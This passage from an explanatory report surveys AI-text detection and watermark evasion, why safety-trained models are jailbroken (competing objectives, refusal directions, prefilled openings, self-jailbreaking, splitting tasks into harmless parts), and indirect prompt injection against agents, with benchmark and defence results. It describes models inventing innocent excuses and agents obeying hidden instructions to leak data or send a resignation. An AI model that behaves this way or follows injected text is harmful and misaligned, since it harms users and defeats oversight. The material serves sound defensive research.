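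Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested detection on about 500 watermarked passages of 200 tokens from a small model. With δ = 2, they detected 98.4% of the passages and had no false positives. With δ = 1, they detected 76.7%. Most of the passages they missed had left the model little choice of words, as with memorised text.

*Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that z is an approximation and that detectors using it flag somewhat more unmarked text than the theoretical false-positive rate predicts. Repetition can also mislead the detector. If a human-written article mentions Barack Obama fifty times and the rule happens to favour "Obama" after "Barack", each mention counts as evidence of a watermark, unless the detector counts each distinct word pair only once.

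### Tests on unfamiliar and altered text

Detector developers often claim an accuracy of 99% or more. In *RAID*, Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) checked such claims with a benchmark of over 6 million machine-written texts from 11 models, covering eight kinds of writing and 11 kinds of alteration. They tested 12 detectors and found that alterations, unfamiliar models and changes in how a model picks its words easily fooled them.

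In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) tested nine detectors on a sample from RAID. They set each one to flag 1% of unaltered human texts and measured how many machine-written texts it caught. The table shows results for five of them. The last column gives the results after synonyms had replaced about a fifth of the words.

| Detector | Type | Unaltered | Paraphrased | Synonyms |
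|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | Statistical | 74% | 68% | 30% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Statistical | 69% | 59% | 22% |
| Average log-probability | Statistical | 21% | 6% | 9% |
| RADAR | Trained | 24% | 21% | 16% |
| RoBERTa | Trained | 23% | 19% | 17% |

Replacing words with synonyms weakens the statistical tests most, because the synonyms are less likely than the words they replace. But for eight of the nine detectors, the model that wrote the text mattered even more.

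The paraphrases came from DIPPER, a model released in 2023, and reduced detection less than paraphrasing did in early studies. A paraphrasing model produces patterns of its own, which a detector may recognise. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) reports that light rewording by a small model made ChatGPT's answers easier to tell from human ones. A second, heavier round cut one trained classifier's detection rate from 99.5% to 67.5%. Paraphrasers designed to evade detectors are much more effective. Shill and Nandi cite one, trained by trial and error, for which detectors caught an average of 0.1% of texts at a 1% false-positive rate.

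Many texts are partly human and partly machine-written. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) reports that Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars caught 91–94% of texts that came straight from a model in another benchmark, but only 15–31% of human texts that a model had rewritten. Whether the undetected rewrites count as misses depends on the detector's purpose. They would for a school that forbids any use of chatbots, but not for one that allows help with wording.

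Benchmarks can also overstate how well detectors work. *Humanized but Still True?* cites a finding that in several collections of scientific text, differences in line breaks were enough to tell human texts from machine-written ones. A detector trained on such data could score well by relying on line breaks, without learning how human and machine writing differ.

### False accusations

A threshold that flags 1% of human texts in a benchmark can flag a far larger share of them elsewhere. The best-known case is a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, which Shill and Nandi cite. In it, detectors wrongly flagged over 60% of essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test. This probably happened because people with a smaller vocabulary choose more predictable words.

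Detectors can also be less reliable on short texts. When Shill and Nandi cut texts to 50 words, RADAR flagged 61% of the human-written ones as machine-written. Fast-DetectGPT still flagged only 1% of them, but it caught only 32% of machine-written texts, down from 72%. Binoculars was about equally accurate at every length.

Their most striking result came from altering the human texts too, which most studies don't do. After they inserted invisible characters, the average log-probability test flagged 98% of human texts as machine-written, and Binoculars flagged 62%. Someone could use this trick to get another person's work flagged, or a writer could add the characters by accident when copying from a program that inserts them. Once a program had removed the characters, the log-probability test again flagged 1% of human texts, but this clean-up can't undo synonym swaps.

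Newer detectors wrongly flag ordinary text as machine-written far less often than older ones. *IdeaLens* (2026) reports a test on 10,000 web pages from April 2019, before ChatGPT existed, so any flag was a mistake. One detector flagged a single page, and three others, including the commercial detector Pangram 4, flagged none. These results may not hold for language learners' essays, and the test doesn't measure how much machine-written text the detectors miss.

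### Watermarks in use

Google has marked Gemini's text with a watermark called SynthID-Text since before any law required it. The program draws several candidate words using the model's own probabilities and pairs them off in a tournament. The word with the higher score wins each pair, and a secret key and the preceding words, generally four tokens, determine the scores. Kirchenbauer's rule makes some words likelier than they are under the model's own probabilities, whereas SynthID-Text mainly changes where the randomness comes from. *Watermarking* (2026) recounts a trial on about 20 million live Gemini responses in which users' ratings showed no significant loss of quality. Google's detector also has a third possible result, "uncertain", for texts with too little evidence either way.

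A watermarking rule that depends on four preceding tokens is harder to work out from the model's output than one that depends on a single token, but edits damage its pattern more easily. If someone replaces a quarter of the tokens at random, about 56% of the pattern survives with one preceding token (0.75²) and about 24% with four (0.75⁵).

The EU's AI Act made watermarks common. Since 2 August 2026 it has required providers to make generated text recognisable by machines, with an exception for very short text. Ball (2026) explains in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* that systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Anthropic adopted a version of SynthID-Text for new Claude models worldwide and has since extended it to several older ones.

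OpenAI developed its own method, textGrain, and announced in October that it would mark eligible ChatGPT text in the EU. It had hesitated for years. In 2024, OpenAI said that it had a watermark detector but that evading it was "trivial", for instance by having another model rewrite the text (The Decoder, 2024). It also worried about the effect on non-native speakers who use ChatGPT to improve their English.

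The published figures for textGrain suggest that the problem remains. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that at a 1% false-positive rate the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token passages. It did substantially worse on mathematics, where word choice is more limited. Changing a quarter of the words reduced detection to 17%. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations.

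According to Anthropic, even a clear detection of its mark shows only that Claude was probably involved, and can't distinguish a text that Claude wrote from one it heavily edited. If someone writes an essay in their own language and has Claude translate it, the whole translation carries the mark, because Claude chose every word. If Claude only corrects the grammar, it may change too few words for the mark to be detectable.

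Few people have access to the detectors. OpenAI limits its detector to approved researchers and expert organisations. Anthropic offers access to groups such as regulators, journalists and fact-checkers, and to businesses that have to check their own output (*How Claude marks AI-generated content*). Byrne (2026) reports in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that Scott Aaronson, who proposed a text watermark in 2022 while working at OpenAI, was pleased with the law but disappointed that the public has no effective detection tools. There is a case for restricting access, because an attacker with a public detector could keep rewording a text until the detector no longer flagged it. But because each company has its own key, a fact-checker would have to consult every company in turn.

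Outsiders have trouble confirming even that a model has a watermark. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) ran ten versions of a published test on a Claude model that Anthropic said was watermarked, and none detected a watermark. A redesigned test found a shift in the model's word choices that was absent from two unmarked Claude models. However, the marked model had refused 44% of the requests, unevenly across the test conditions, so the result was inconclusive under the rules set beforehand. When Anthropic later watermarked the other two models, one of them showed a similar shift, which makes a watermark the most likely explanation.

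### Models without a watermark

Watermarking cannot identify text from a model that doesn't use it. Anyone who runs an open-weight model controls how it picks words and can switch a watermark off. Kirchenbauer and colleagues acknowledged this in their threat model, where they assumed that any unmarked model available to the attacker is much weaker than the marked one. An attacker with an equally good unmarked model would use that instead.

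Watermarking assumes that attackers will use a marked model. That assumption was reasonable in early 2023 but is now doubtful, at least for the writing that fraud and propaganda require. Czybik's team wrote phishing emails with open-weight models on its own hardware, and GPT-3's propaganda articles were nearly as persuasive as real ones. Attackers who prefer a marked model can also use an unmarked one to reword its output. Watermarks are therefore mostly useful for detecting text from people who aren't trying to hide its origin or don't know about the mark.

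### Could detection become impossible?

Sadasivan and colleagues, whom Shill and Nandi cite, argue that the weakness of detectors is fundamental. Developers train models to imitate human writing, and as they succeed, the difference that detectors rely on shrinks. Any detector amounts to a choice of which texts to flag. Let D be the largest gap that any such choice can produce between the share of machine-written texts flagged and the share of human texts flagged. Then, by definition,

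share of machine texts caught ≤ share of human texts flagged + D

If the two kinds of text never overlap, D is 1 and a perfect detector is possible. If D is 0.1, no detector that flags 1% of human texts can catch more than 11% of machine-written ones.

The usual reply is that D depends on how much text the detector is given. Suppose some turn of phrase occurs in 50% of human sentences and 60% of a model's. One sentence is hardly any evidence, but the surplus builds up over many sentences, as it does for a watermark. At a 1% false-positive rate, a detector that counted this phrase would catch about 38% of machine-written texts of 100 sentences and about 95% of those of 400. These figures assume that sentences are independent, which real ones aren't, so a real detector would need more text.

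Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different situations. Longer samples help only if some difference remains and one source wrote the whole sample, and a five-sentence phishing email is too short to benefit. The premise of the impossibility argument doesn't hold for watermarked text, which differs from human text for anyone who holds the key, however natural it reads. Rewording shrinks that difference too, but a longer sample can compensate. In one test, a detector still found the watermark after people had thoroughly paraphrased the text, though it needed 800 tokens on average at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000.

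### Uses that detection can support

Detection works best on large amounts of text. To estimate how much of a website is machine-written, a researcher doesn't need to be right about any single page. If a detector catches a share t of machine-written pages and wrongly flags a share f of human ones, and flags a share q of the whole site, then

machine-written share = (q − f) / (t − f)

With t = 0.74, f = 0.01 and q = 0.16, the answer is about 21%. Pages from before ChatGPT give a good estimate of f, but t is harder to estimate because it depends on which models people used. Investigators of an influence operation can similarly pool hundreds of posts from one account or network to get a longer sample than a single post provides.

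A company can use its own watermark to check whether its model helped write a long text from a fraud or propaganda campaign. A strong match is good evidence that it did, but the lack of one doesn't show that a person wrote the text.

Detectors are a poor basis for punishing someone over a single text. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 students hand in essays written by a chatbot, and a teacher uses Binoculars with the rates in the table above. The teacher would catch 37 of them and wrongly accuse 9 or 10 others, so about one accusation in five would be false. If the students were language learners and the detector flagged 60% of their honest essays, as in the study by Liang and colleagues, most accusations would be false. A flag could still be a reason to ask a student about the essay or look at earlier drafts.

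Detectors are also not very useful as fraud filters. Honest businesses use models to write emails too, so a filter that blocked machine-written mail would block a lot of legitimate mail and miss every fraudulent message written by a person. A mail service can identify fraud better by checking what the sender asks the recipient to do and whether the sender is who they claim to be.

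## Why safety-trained models still give harmful answers

A company can train its model to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for fraudulent text. This safety training shows the model harmful requests paired with refusals, or rewards it for refusing, so that a refusal becomes the most likely answer to similar requests. But the underlying knowledge mostly stays in the model, and a user can get at it without retraining the model by using a jailbreak, a wording for which a refusal is no longer the most likely answer.

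### Two proposed causes

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, traced jailbreaks to two weaknesses in training, the first of which they called competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that sets the first two goals against the third. For instance, the attacker might add harmless-looking rules about wording that a refusal would break. Once an answer has begun as if to help, a sudden refusal would be unusual text, so the model tends to carry on.

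The second weakness is mismatched generalisation. Pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may be able to decode a request in an unusual encoding even though its safety training included no examples of refusing requests in that form.

Wei and colleagues tested the first cause by changing one part of an attack at a time. One attack on GPT-4 specified how the answer should begin, and the harmful answers stopped when they replaced that opening with a plain greeting. Another attack set rules about wording, and when they reversed the rules, GPT-4 gave no harmful answers to any of the test requests. The attacks therefore worked only when their instructions conflicted with refusing. The evidence for the second cause was less direct. Encoding the request mattered more than encoding the answer, as the theory predicts, but they couldn't see the companies' training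 data and had to assume that it lacked encoded requests.

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" also argued that larger models would not solve the problem. Competing objectives come from what developers train a model to do, whatever its size. Mismatched generalisation could get worse, because a more capable model can understand requests disguised in more ways. The paper concluded that safeguards have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

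Both causes are still hypotheses. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes them as the prominent explanation but says researchers don't understand well enough why particular attacks work. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) extends the second cause to combinations of attacks. A model might resist two attacks when each is used alone but fail when they are used together, because the combination is less like anything in its safety training.

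Some models may also be more compliant than others. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, compared 79 models and found that answers to harmless prompts predicted a model's susceptibility to jailbreaks about as well as answers to a typical category of harmful prompts. This suggests a general way of responding rather than gaps in particular subjects, but it is consistent with either cause.

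### How a jailbreak differs from an adversarial example

A jailbreak, like an adversarial example, is an input that ends up on the wrong side of a boundary, in this case the one between requests the model answers and requests it refuses. But the attacker works under different limits. Someone who attacks a classifier has to keep the altered text close to the original. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, define a successful jailbreak by the answer instead:

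Judge(M(T(P)), P) = true

P is the original harmful request, T is the attacker's rewriting of it, and M is the model. Judge evaluates whether the answer serves the purpose of P, without using the rewritten request.

This formula doesn't limit how far T(P) may differ from P. The message doesn't need to look innocent or even natural, since it doesn't have to deceive a person. This gives the attacker far more freedom than swapping synonyms does. It also makes a certificate hard to define, because a certificate has to state which changes it covers, and jailbreaks have no obvious set of changes to list.

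The attacker's task is harder because the answer must also be usable. A rewritten request fails if it avoids a refusal but confuses the model or produces an answer too vague to use. Wei and colleagues counted any answer on the right subject as a success without scoring its quality, so some of their successes may have had little practical value.

Most methods belong to one of four broad families, though many attacks combine them:

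- Changed framing presents the request as part of a role, a story or a legitimate job, or tries to persuade the model.
- Unfamiliar form puts the request into a code, language or layout that the model can read but that its safety training didn't cover.
- Gradual conversation approaches the harmful request over several messages, each a small step from the one before.
- Automated search has a program, often another language model, generate variations and keep those that come closest to working.

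Framing doesn't require technical skill. Penn Today's *How basic persuasion can bypass AI safeguards* reports research suggesting that many of the persuasion tactics that work on people may also work on models.

### What happens inside the model

A successful attack doesn't by itself show which cause was responsible. For example, a role-play prompt gives instructions that conflict with refusing, but it may also be unlike anything in the safety training. With an open-weight model, researchers can try to tell the two causes apart by examining the model's internal numbers.

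As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a vector for every token. Researchers average these vectors over many harmful requests and over many harmless ones, and take the difference:

d = average vector for harmful requests − average vector for harmless requests

The further a new request's vector lies in direction d, the more the request resembles the harmful ones. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds on two earlier findings of this kind. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found a direction that controls refusal. Removing it stopped models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a separate direction for harmfulness. They measured it at the end of the user's request, whereas the refusal direction appears just before the answer. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful without refusing it.

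Chua and colleagues measured both signals in Llama-3.1-8B, using successful examples of three attacks. The table shows the signals before the model had written anything.

| Input | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful request | High | High |
| Harmless request | Low | Low |
| Request to a persona | High | Low |
| Request reworded by another model | Low | High |
| Request disguised as code | Low | Low |

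The persona attack fits competing objectives, since the harmfulness signal was present but did not lead to a refusal. The code attack looks more like mismatched generalisation, because neither the harmfulness signal nor the refusal signal appeared. The reworded requests are harder to explain, because the model answered them even though the refusal signal was high, so that signal can't be the whole mechanism. There was also only one attack of each kind, and the results may not carry over to other models. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) reports that jailbreaks reduced the harmfulness signal strongly in one model and much less in another.

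The harmfulness signal returned while the model was writing its harmful answers, which Chua and colleagues interpret as recognition that comes too late. That may overstate what the model recognizes, because they defined the signal during the answer as the difference between harmful and harmless answers, so any harmful answer should score high. However, this signal did point in much the same direction as the signal for harmful requests. When they fine-tuned the model so that the two signals rose together, the average success rate of four attacks fell by more than three quarters. The fine-tuning also included ordinary examples of refusals, which may account for part of the drop.

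In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same subject and in the same form, then put the same role-play text around both. In three models, when the role-play overcame a refusal, the internal difference between harmful and harmless requests kept 75–80% of its usual strength at the request itself, but only 9–14% at the point where the answer begins. When the model still refused, 26–30% remained at that point.

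They then restored the missing difference at the start of the answer, and with the best settings the models refused every request again. They had chosen those settings on the same requests, so the perfect score is probably too optimistic, but the experiment shows that this part of the computation affects refusal. Changing it is an imprecise way to control safety, since in a related test on new requests, an edit meant to undo one part of the role-play raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma.

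The parts of the role-play also reinforced one another. Adding a scenario to a prompt that already contained rules about the answer raised harmful compliance by 38.4 percentage points on average, and adding the rules to a scenario raised it by 53.7. This fits the idea that a model can resist each part of an attack better than the parts combined.

### The first words of an answer

Some attackers can write the first few words of the model's answer, for instance if they run an open-weight model. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, found that an agreeable opening cut refusals in a small Qwen model from 100% to 3%. The requests that the model now answered had the same high harmfulness scores, which the opening could not have changed because the model processes the request first. With a weaker opening, the model still refused 41 of 70 requests. These tended to have higher harmfulness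 scores than the ones it answered, as one would expect if the harmfulness signal pushed the model towards refusing and the opening pushed it towards answering.

Kwon next strengthened the harmfulness signal at different points in the inserted words and the 18 tokens after them. Strengthening it in the first half of this text brought refusals back to 42%, but in the second half, even double the strength brought them to only 6%. Refusal therefore seems to depend on the first few tokens of an answer, and once an attack gets past them, the model probably won't refuse.

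To find out why the opening is so effective, Kwon repeated part of the experiment on a base model, which has no safety training to disable. Blocking the model's access to the inserted words reduced harmful continuations from 64% to 25%, while an equal amount of blocking elsewhere left them at 64%. The opening must therefore work mainly through the model's ordinary tendency to continue a text. This is some of the most direct evidence for competing objectives, although it comes from small models.

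Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, located the conflict in particular attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. In Llama-2, they found that some heads supported refusal and others supported continuing the text. One set of attack prompts succeeded 58% of the time. Making three of the refusal heads five times as strong reduced the success rate to 16%, and doing the same to three continuation heads raised it to 92%.

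Deng and colleagues had sorted the heads by how switching them off affected the attack, so it isn't surprising that strengthening them had opposite effects. The size of the difference three heads could make is more surprising. The team also cut each answer off after 32 tokens, so the figures measure whether the model began to comply, not whether it gave useful help. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) reports that jailbreaks weaken the influence of the heads that matter most for refusal. A safeguard that depends on so few components may be easier to get around.

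An internal difference between jailbreaks and ordinary prompts isn't necessarily evidence of a failed safeguard. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) could tell the two apart by the internal patterns they produced, even in base models and in a model whose refusals had been removed. Those patterns may just show that jailbreaks are unusual texts, and the paper doesn't treat them as proof of a cause.

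### Why reasoning can help and hurt

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which could let them work out what a disguised request means before they commit to the opening of a response. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that reasoning models tend to be more vulnerable when they have less time to think, and describes an attack that tries to shorten their reasoning. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that longer reasoning also protected smaller open-weight models when attackers couldn't see it, but made them less robust when attackers could, perhaps because it gives harmful information more places to appear.

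In *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), extra reasoning helped most when earlier training had already made the model robust and the attack resembled its training data. Reasoning may therefore do little about mismatched generalisation in the least robust models.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, doubt that the written reasoning has much effect on whether a model refuses. For four open-weight models, they trained a simple classifier to predict, from the model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning, whether it would eventually refuse. The balanced accuracy was 76% to 88%, compared with 50% for guessing. Being predictable this early isn't a fault in itself, since many requests are easy to judge. But when the researchers kept the first fifth of the reasoning and had the model finish it several times, the outcome seldom changed.

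Turning reasoning on changed the usual outcome for at most 30% of requests. Three of the four models answered more harmful and harmless requests, and the fourth answered fewer of both. Ri and colleagues compared different models on a different mix of requests, so these results don't contradict the finding that longer reasoning protects against attacks.

A model's reasoning can produce the excuse for answering a harmful request that a user would otherwise have to supply in a jailbreak. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) tested models after further training on subjects such as mathematics and programming. The retrained models complied with 60% to 95% of openly harmful requests, compared with fewer than 5% before the training. In many cases, the models assumed in their reasoning that the user had an innocent purpose the user had never mentioned, such as testing a shop's defences against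 card theft.

The retrained models could still recognise harm. When Yong and Bach asked them to label the same requests as safe or unsafe, the models were right 95% to 99% of the time. The models invented excuses in only 20% to 60% of the cases where they gave harmful answers, so the excuses don't explain the whole change. Adding as few as 50 examples of reasoning about safety to the training data produced a model that refused over 95% of harmful requests. This small addition is a repair for openly harmful requests, which the retrained models had answered without a jailbreak.

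### Harmful projects made of harmless requests

Better judgement can help only if there is something in the message to judge. An attacker can divide a harmful project into requests that are each innocent, as some of the users in Anthropic's misuse report did. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) points out that such an attacker doesn't need to trick the model at all. In outline, the method is

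X → X₁, …, Xₙ → Y₁, …, Yₙ → Y

where X is the harmful project, the Xs with numbers are the separate questions, the Ys with numbers are the answers, and Y is the finished result. The attacker uses a strong model only for the middle step. A weaker model without safeguards, or a person, can divide the project and put the answers together.

A safeguard that checks one message at a time can't distinguish malicious requests from ordinary ones when the wording is identical, however accurate it becomes. Suppose 10,000 people send the same message asking how to copy a table from a database, and one of them plans to steal the data. A rule that blocks that person's request also blocks the requests of 9,999 people with ordinary reasons for asking.

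*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested how splitting harmful tasks into parts affects AI agents, using 253 tasks such as stealing data and falsifying records. GPT-4o split each task into six parts on average. The agent received the parts one at a time, with its conversation history erased between them, as if they came from different accounts. Three safety classifiers that saw each part separately rated about 97% of the parts harmless.

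| | Refused, whole task | Refused, split task | Completed, whole task | Completed, split task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six agents | 88.3–96.4% | 5.5–16.6% | At most 2.8% | 42.7–68.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

Two of the six agents were built on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. When agents failed to complete a split task, they had usually made a mistake rather than refused. Splitting may also make the work easier, since Qwen3-Coder-30B completed twice as many tasks after they were split, although it had refused fewer than a quarter of them when they were whole. A small Llama model with its refusals removed accepted every whole task but completed none, so an attacker has a reason to want a stronger model.

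The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of splitting, because some of the divided tasks stored a harmful instruction in a file and had a later request refer to it. That is closer to concealment than to a set of innocent requests. But if the parts really are ordinary, the attacker doesn't need to conceal anything. The company then has to consider a user's requests together to recognize their combined purpose, and an attacker can respond by spreading them over several accounts or several companies' models.

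## Instructions hidden in the text a model reads

Suppose a shopper asks an assistant to summarise a web page that compares kettles. At the bottom of the page, in type too pale for a person to notice, the owner has told any AI reading it to praise one brand. The assistant obeys and writes a summary that favours that brand. This attack is called a prompt injection. Unlike in a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker and wants the harmful answer, the user is the victim of a third party, who only had to write something the assistant would read.

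### Why a model can't separate data from commands

An assistant of this kind is an ordinary program built around a model. Before each answer, the program joins several texts into one:

input = developer's instructions + user's request + web page

The model reads this as a single stream of tokens and predicts what comes next. The program can put markers between the parts, but the markers are tokens too, and the model learns what they mean only from training. Nothing in the architecture determines which text the model should treat as instructions. The hidden line on the kettle page reads like an instruction, and developers train models to follow instructions.

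Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 blog post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that this fix won't work for language models because they have no separate channel for data. Prompt injection may therefore never be fully preventable. Blocking known phrases doesn't help much either, because attackers can keep rewording their instructions, as spammers did with their sales pitches.

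### How the harm grows with access

The damage depends on what the assistant can do besides read.

- If it can only read outside text and answer, the attacker can distort the answer, for instance by recommending a scam website.
- If it can also read the user's private files, it might put private details in its answer. Only the user sees that answer, so the attacker gains little.
- If it can also send messages, a hidden instruction can tell it to find the user's tax documents and email them to the attacker.
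- If it can make payments or delete files, the attacker can do harm without stealing any data.
- If it keeps notes between conversations, the instruction may stay in its memory after the user has closed the page.

An attacker can steal data this way only if the model reads outside text, has access to private data and can send data out, so removing any one of these prevents the theft. But an email assistant needs all three to be useful. David C advises developers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use.

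### From typed tricks to attacks on agents

In September 2022, Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, when asked to translate a sentence, would instead obey an order contained in it. Willison (2022) discussed these examples in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. Two months later, *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) described such attacks as aiming either to replace the task the developer gave the model or to make the model reveal the developer's instructions. Simple handwritten inputs were enough for both. These were direct injections, in which the attacker types to the model and the developer loses control of it.

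Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. In this attack, the attacker plants an instruction in a web page, email or document for someone else's assistant to read. They showed that text invisible to the user could influence Microsoft's Bing Chat when it read the page open in the user's browser. They also foresaw data theft, fraud, persistent control through an assistant's memory, and injections that spread from one email assistant to the next. Some of their demonstrations used applications they had built, because few real assistants could do much at the time.

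Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that a flaw called EchoLeak let attackers steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, without the user doing anything. In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack that sent a user's whole WhatsApp history to a stranger. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) explains that asking the user to approve each new tool gave no protection, because the attack worked through a tool the user had already approved. That October OpenAI launched Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, and Fortune (2025) reports that researchers soon changed the agent's behaviour with a few words hidden in a Google Doc.

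OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a demonstration of a more elaborate attack, which OpenAI found itself. A user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent comes across a planted email in the inbox, follows its instructions, and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive.

Researchers staged most of these cases, but criminals have begun to use the method too. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found live websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, describes criminals developing tools for these attacks. SmarterArticles cites the security company Check Point, which recorded a roughly fivefold rise in detected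 indirect injections between March and May 2026, to almost 1% of all the prompts it observed. Some of that rise may come from better detection or from people testing their own systems. Hidden instructions on a website show that someone tried an attack, but not that any agent paid.

### A test bench for agents

Incident reports can't show how often attacks succeed, so researchers built simulated offices and banks to measure this. The best known simulation is the benchmark *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which has four environments covering office work, the messaging service Slack, travel booking and banking. Each test case pairs a user's task, such as paying a bill, with an attacker's goal, such as sending money to another account. The first version had 97 user tasks and 629 pairs, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts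 the number of pairs at over 900.

The benchmark measures how many tasks the agent completes with and without an attack, and how often the attacker's goal is achieved. Ordinary code checks the results, for instance whether the money was transferred, because a language model doing the checking might also follow the injected instructions.

In one test, the standard attack succeeded against GPT-4o in 47.7% of cases. The rate varied widely by environment and was 92% in the Slack environment, where the attacker controlled much of the text the agent read. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker ones often followed the injected instructions but failed to carry them out. A low attack success rate can therefore mean that the agent is incompetent, so the benchmark also counts completed tasks.

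### Marking and filtering outside text

The simplest defence marks outside text, by putting special symbols around it or encoding it, and tells the model to ignore any instructions inside. Another repeats the user's request after each piece of outside text. Debenedetti and colleagues found that many of the defences they tried slightly improved the agent's ordinary work, presumably because they emphasised what the user had asked for. But the model can still follow instructions in marked text, and Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *AutoDojo* that marking was one of the less effective defences.

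A detector screens each document before the agent reads it. Ma and colleagues tested detectors and other defences with two attacks. The first was AgentDojo's standard injection, which never changes. In the second, a language model rewrote the injection up to six times, given only how often each earlier version had worked. The agent in these results ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack | Rewritten attack |
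|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Detector | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | A model removes injections | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | Detector | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | Restricts actions, and a model checks for conflicts | 2.6% | 6.4% |

Without any defence, the rewritten attack succeeded 52.4% of the time. PIGuard blocked the fixed attack every time but only halved the risk from an attacker who could try again. PIGuard and ProtectAI also each reduced the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed by a quarter to a half on every model tested, because they removed harmless text that the agent needed.

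Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded more often when the user left more to the agent. With no defence, the fixed attack succeeded in 43.3% of cases where the user gave every detail ("change my address to" a stated address), 63.9% where the user named the action but left the details in a file ("pay the bill in" that file), and 87.5% where the user left the action itself to outside text ("do all the tasks on my to-do list"). Against PIGuard, the rewritten attack succeeded in 17.3% of the first group and 54.2% of the third.

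A detector flags text that reads like an instruction, but every item on a to-do list is an instruction, and one added by an attacker can look just like the others. Even a person couldn't pick it out without knowing what the user had planned, so improving the detector could not fully remove this weakness.

### Training a model to rank its sources

Developers can also train a model on examples with conflicting instructions, rewarding it for putting the developer's instructions first, the user's second, and those in outside text last. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) calls this instruction-hierarchy training. A related method, StruQ, puts instructions and data in separate, clearly formatted sections of the input. In both methods, the model learns the ranking through training, and the program does not enforce it.

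OpenAI trained a language model to write injections by rewarding the ones that worked. This model could test each attempt on a simulated copy of the browser agent before committing to it. OpenAI then trained the agent to ignore the attacks the model had found, one of which was the resignation email. The attacking model can also read the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders can't.

Recent results of such training are good. Cross reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones in OpenAI's tests. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against a browser agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios. On a broader benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

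These small failure rates can still add up over repeated attacks. If an agent resists 97.13% of injections and encounters ten, the chance that it obeys at least one is about 25% (1 − 0.9713¹⁰), assuming independent trials and injections about as hard to resist as those in the test. A result of 0 out of 129 is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence.

Results for one setting may not apply to another. According to VentureBeat, no attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted programming environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, about 98% of attacks would have succeeded by the 20th. The model must therefore have resisted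 some attacks consistently, while others worked after repeated attempts.

Unlike a filter, training takes no tools or text away from the agent, which is its great practical advantage. But training could go too far, because a model that ignored every instruction in outside text could not work through the user's to-do list.

### Keeping outside text away from decisions

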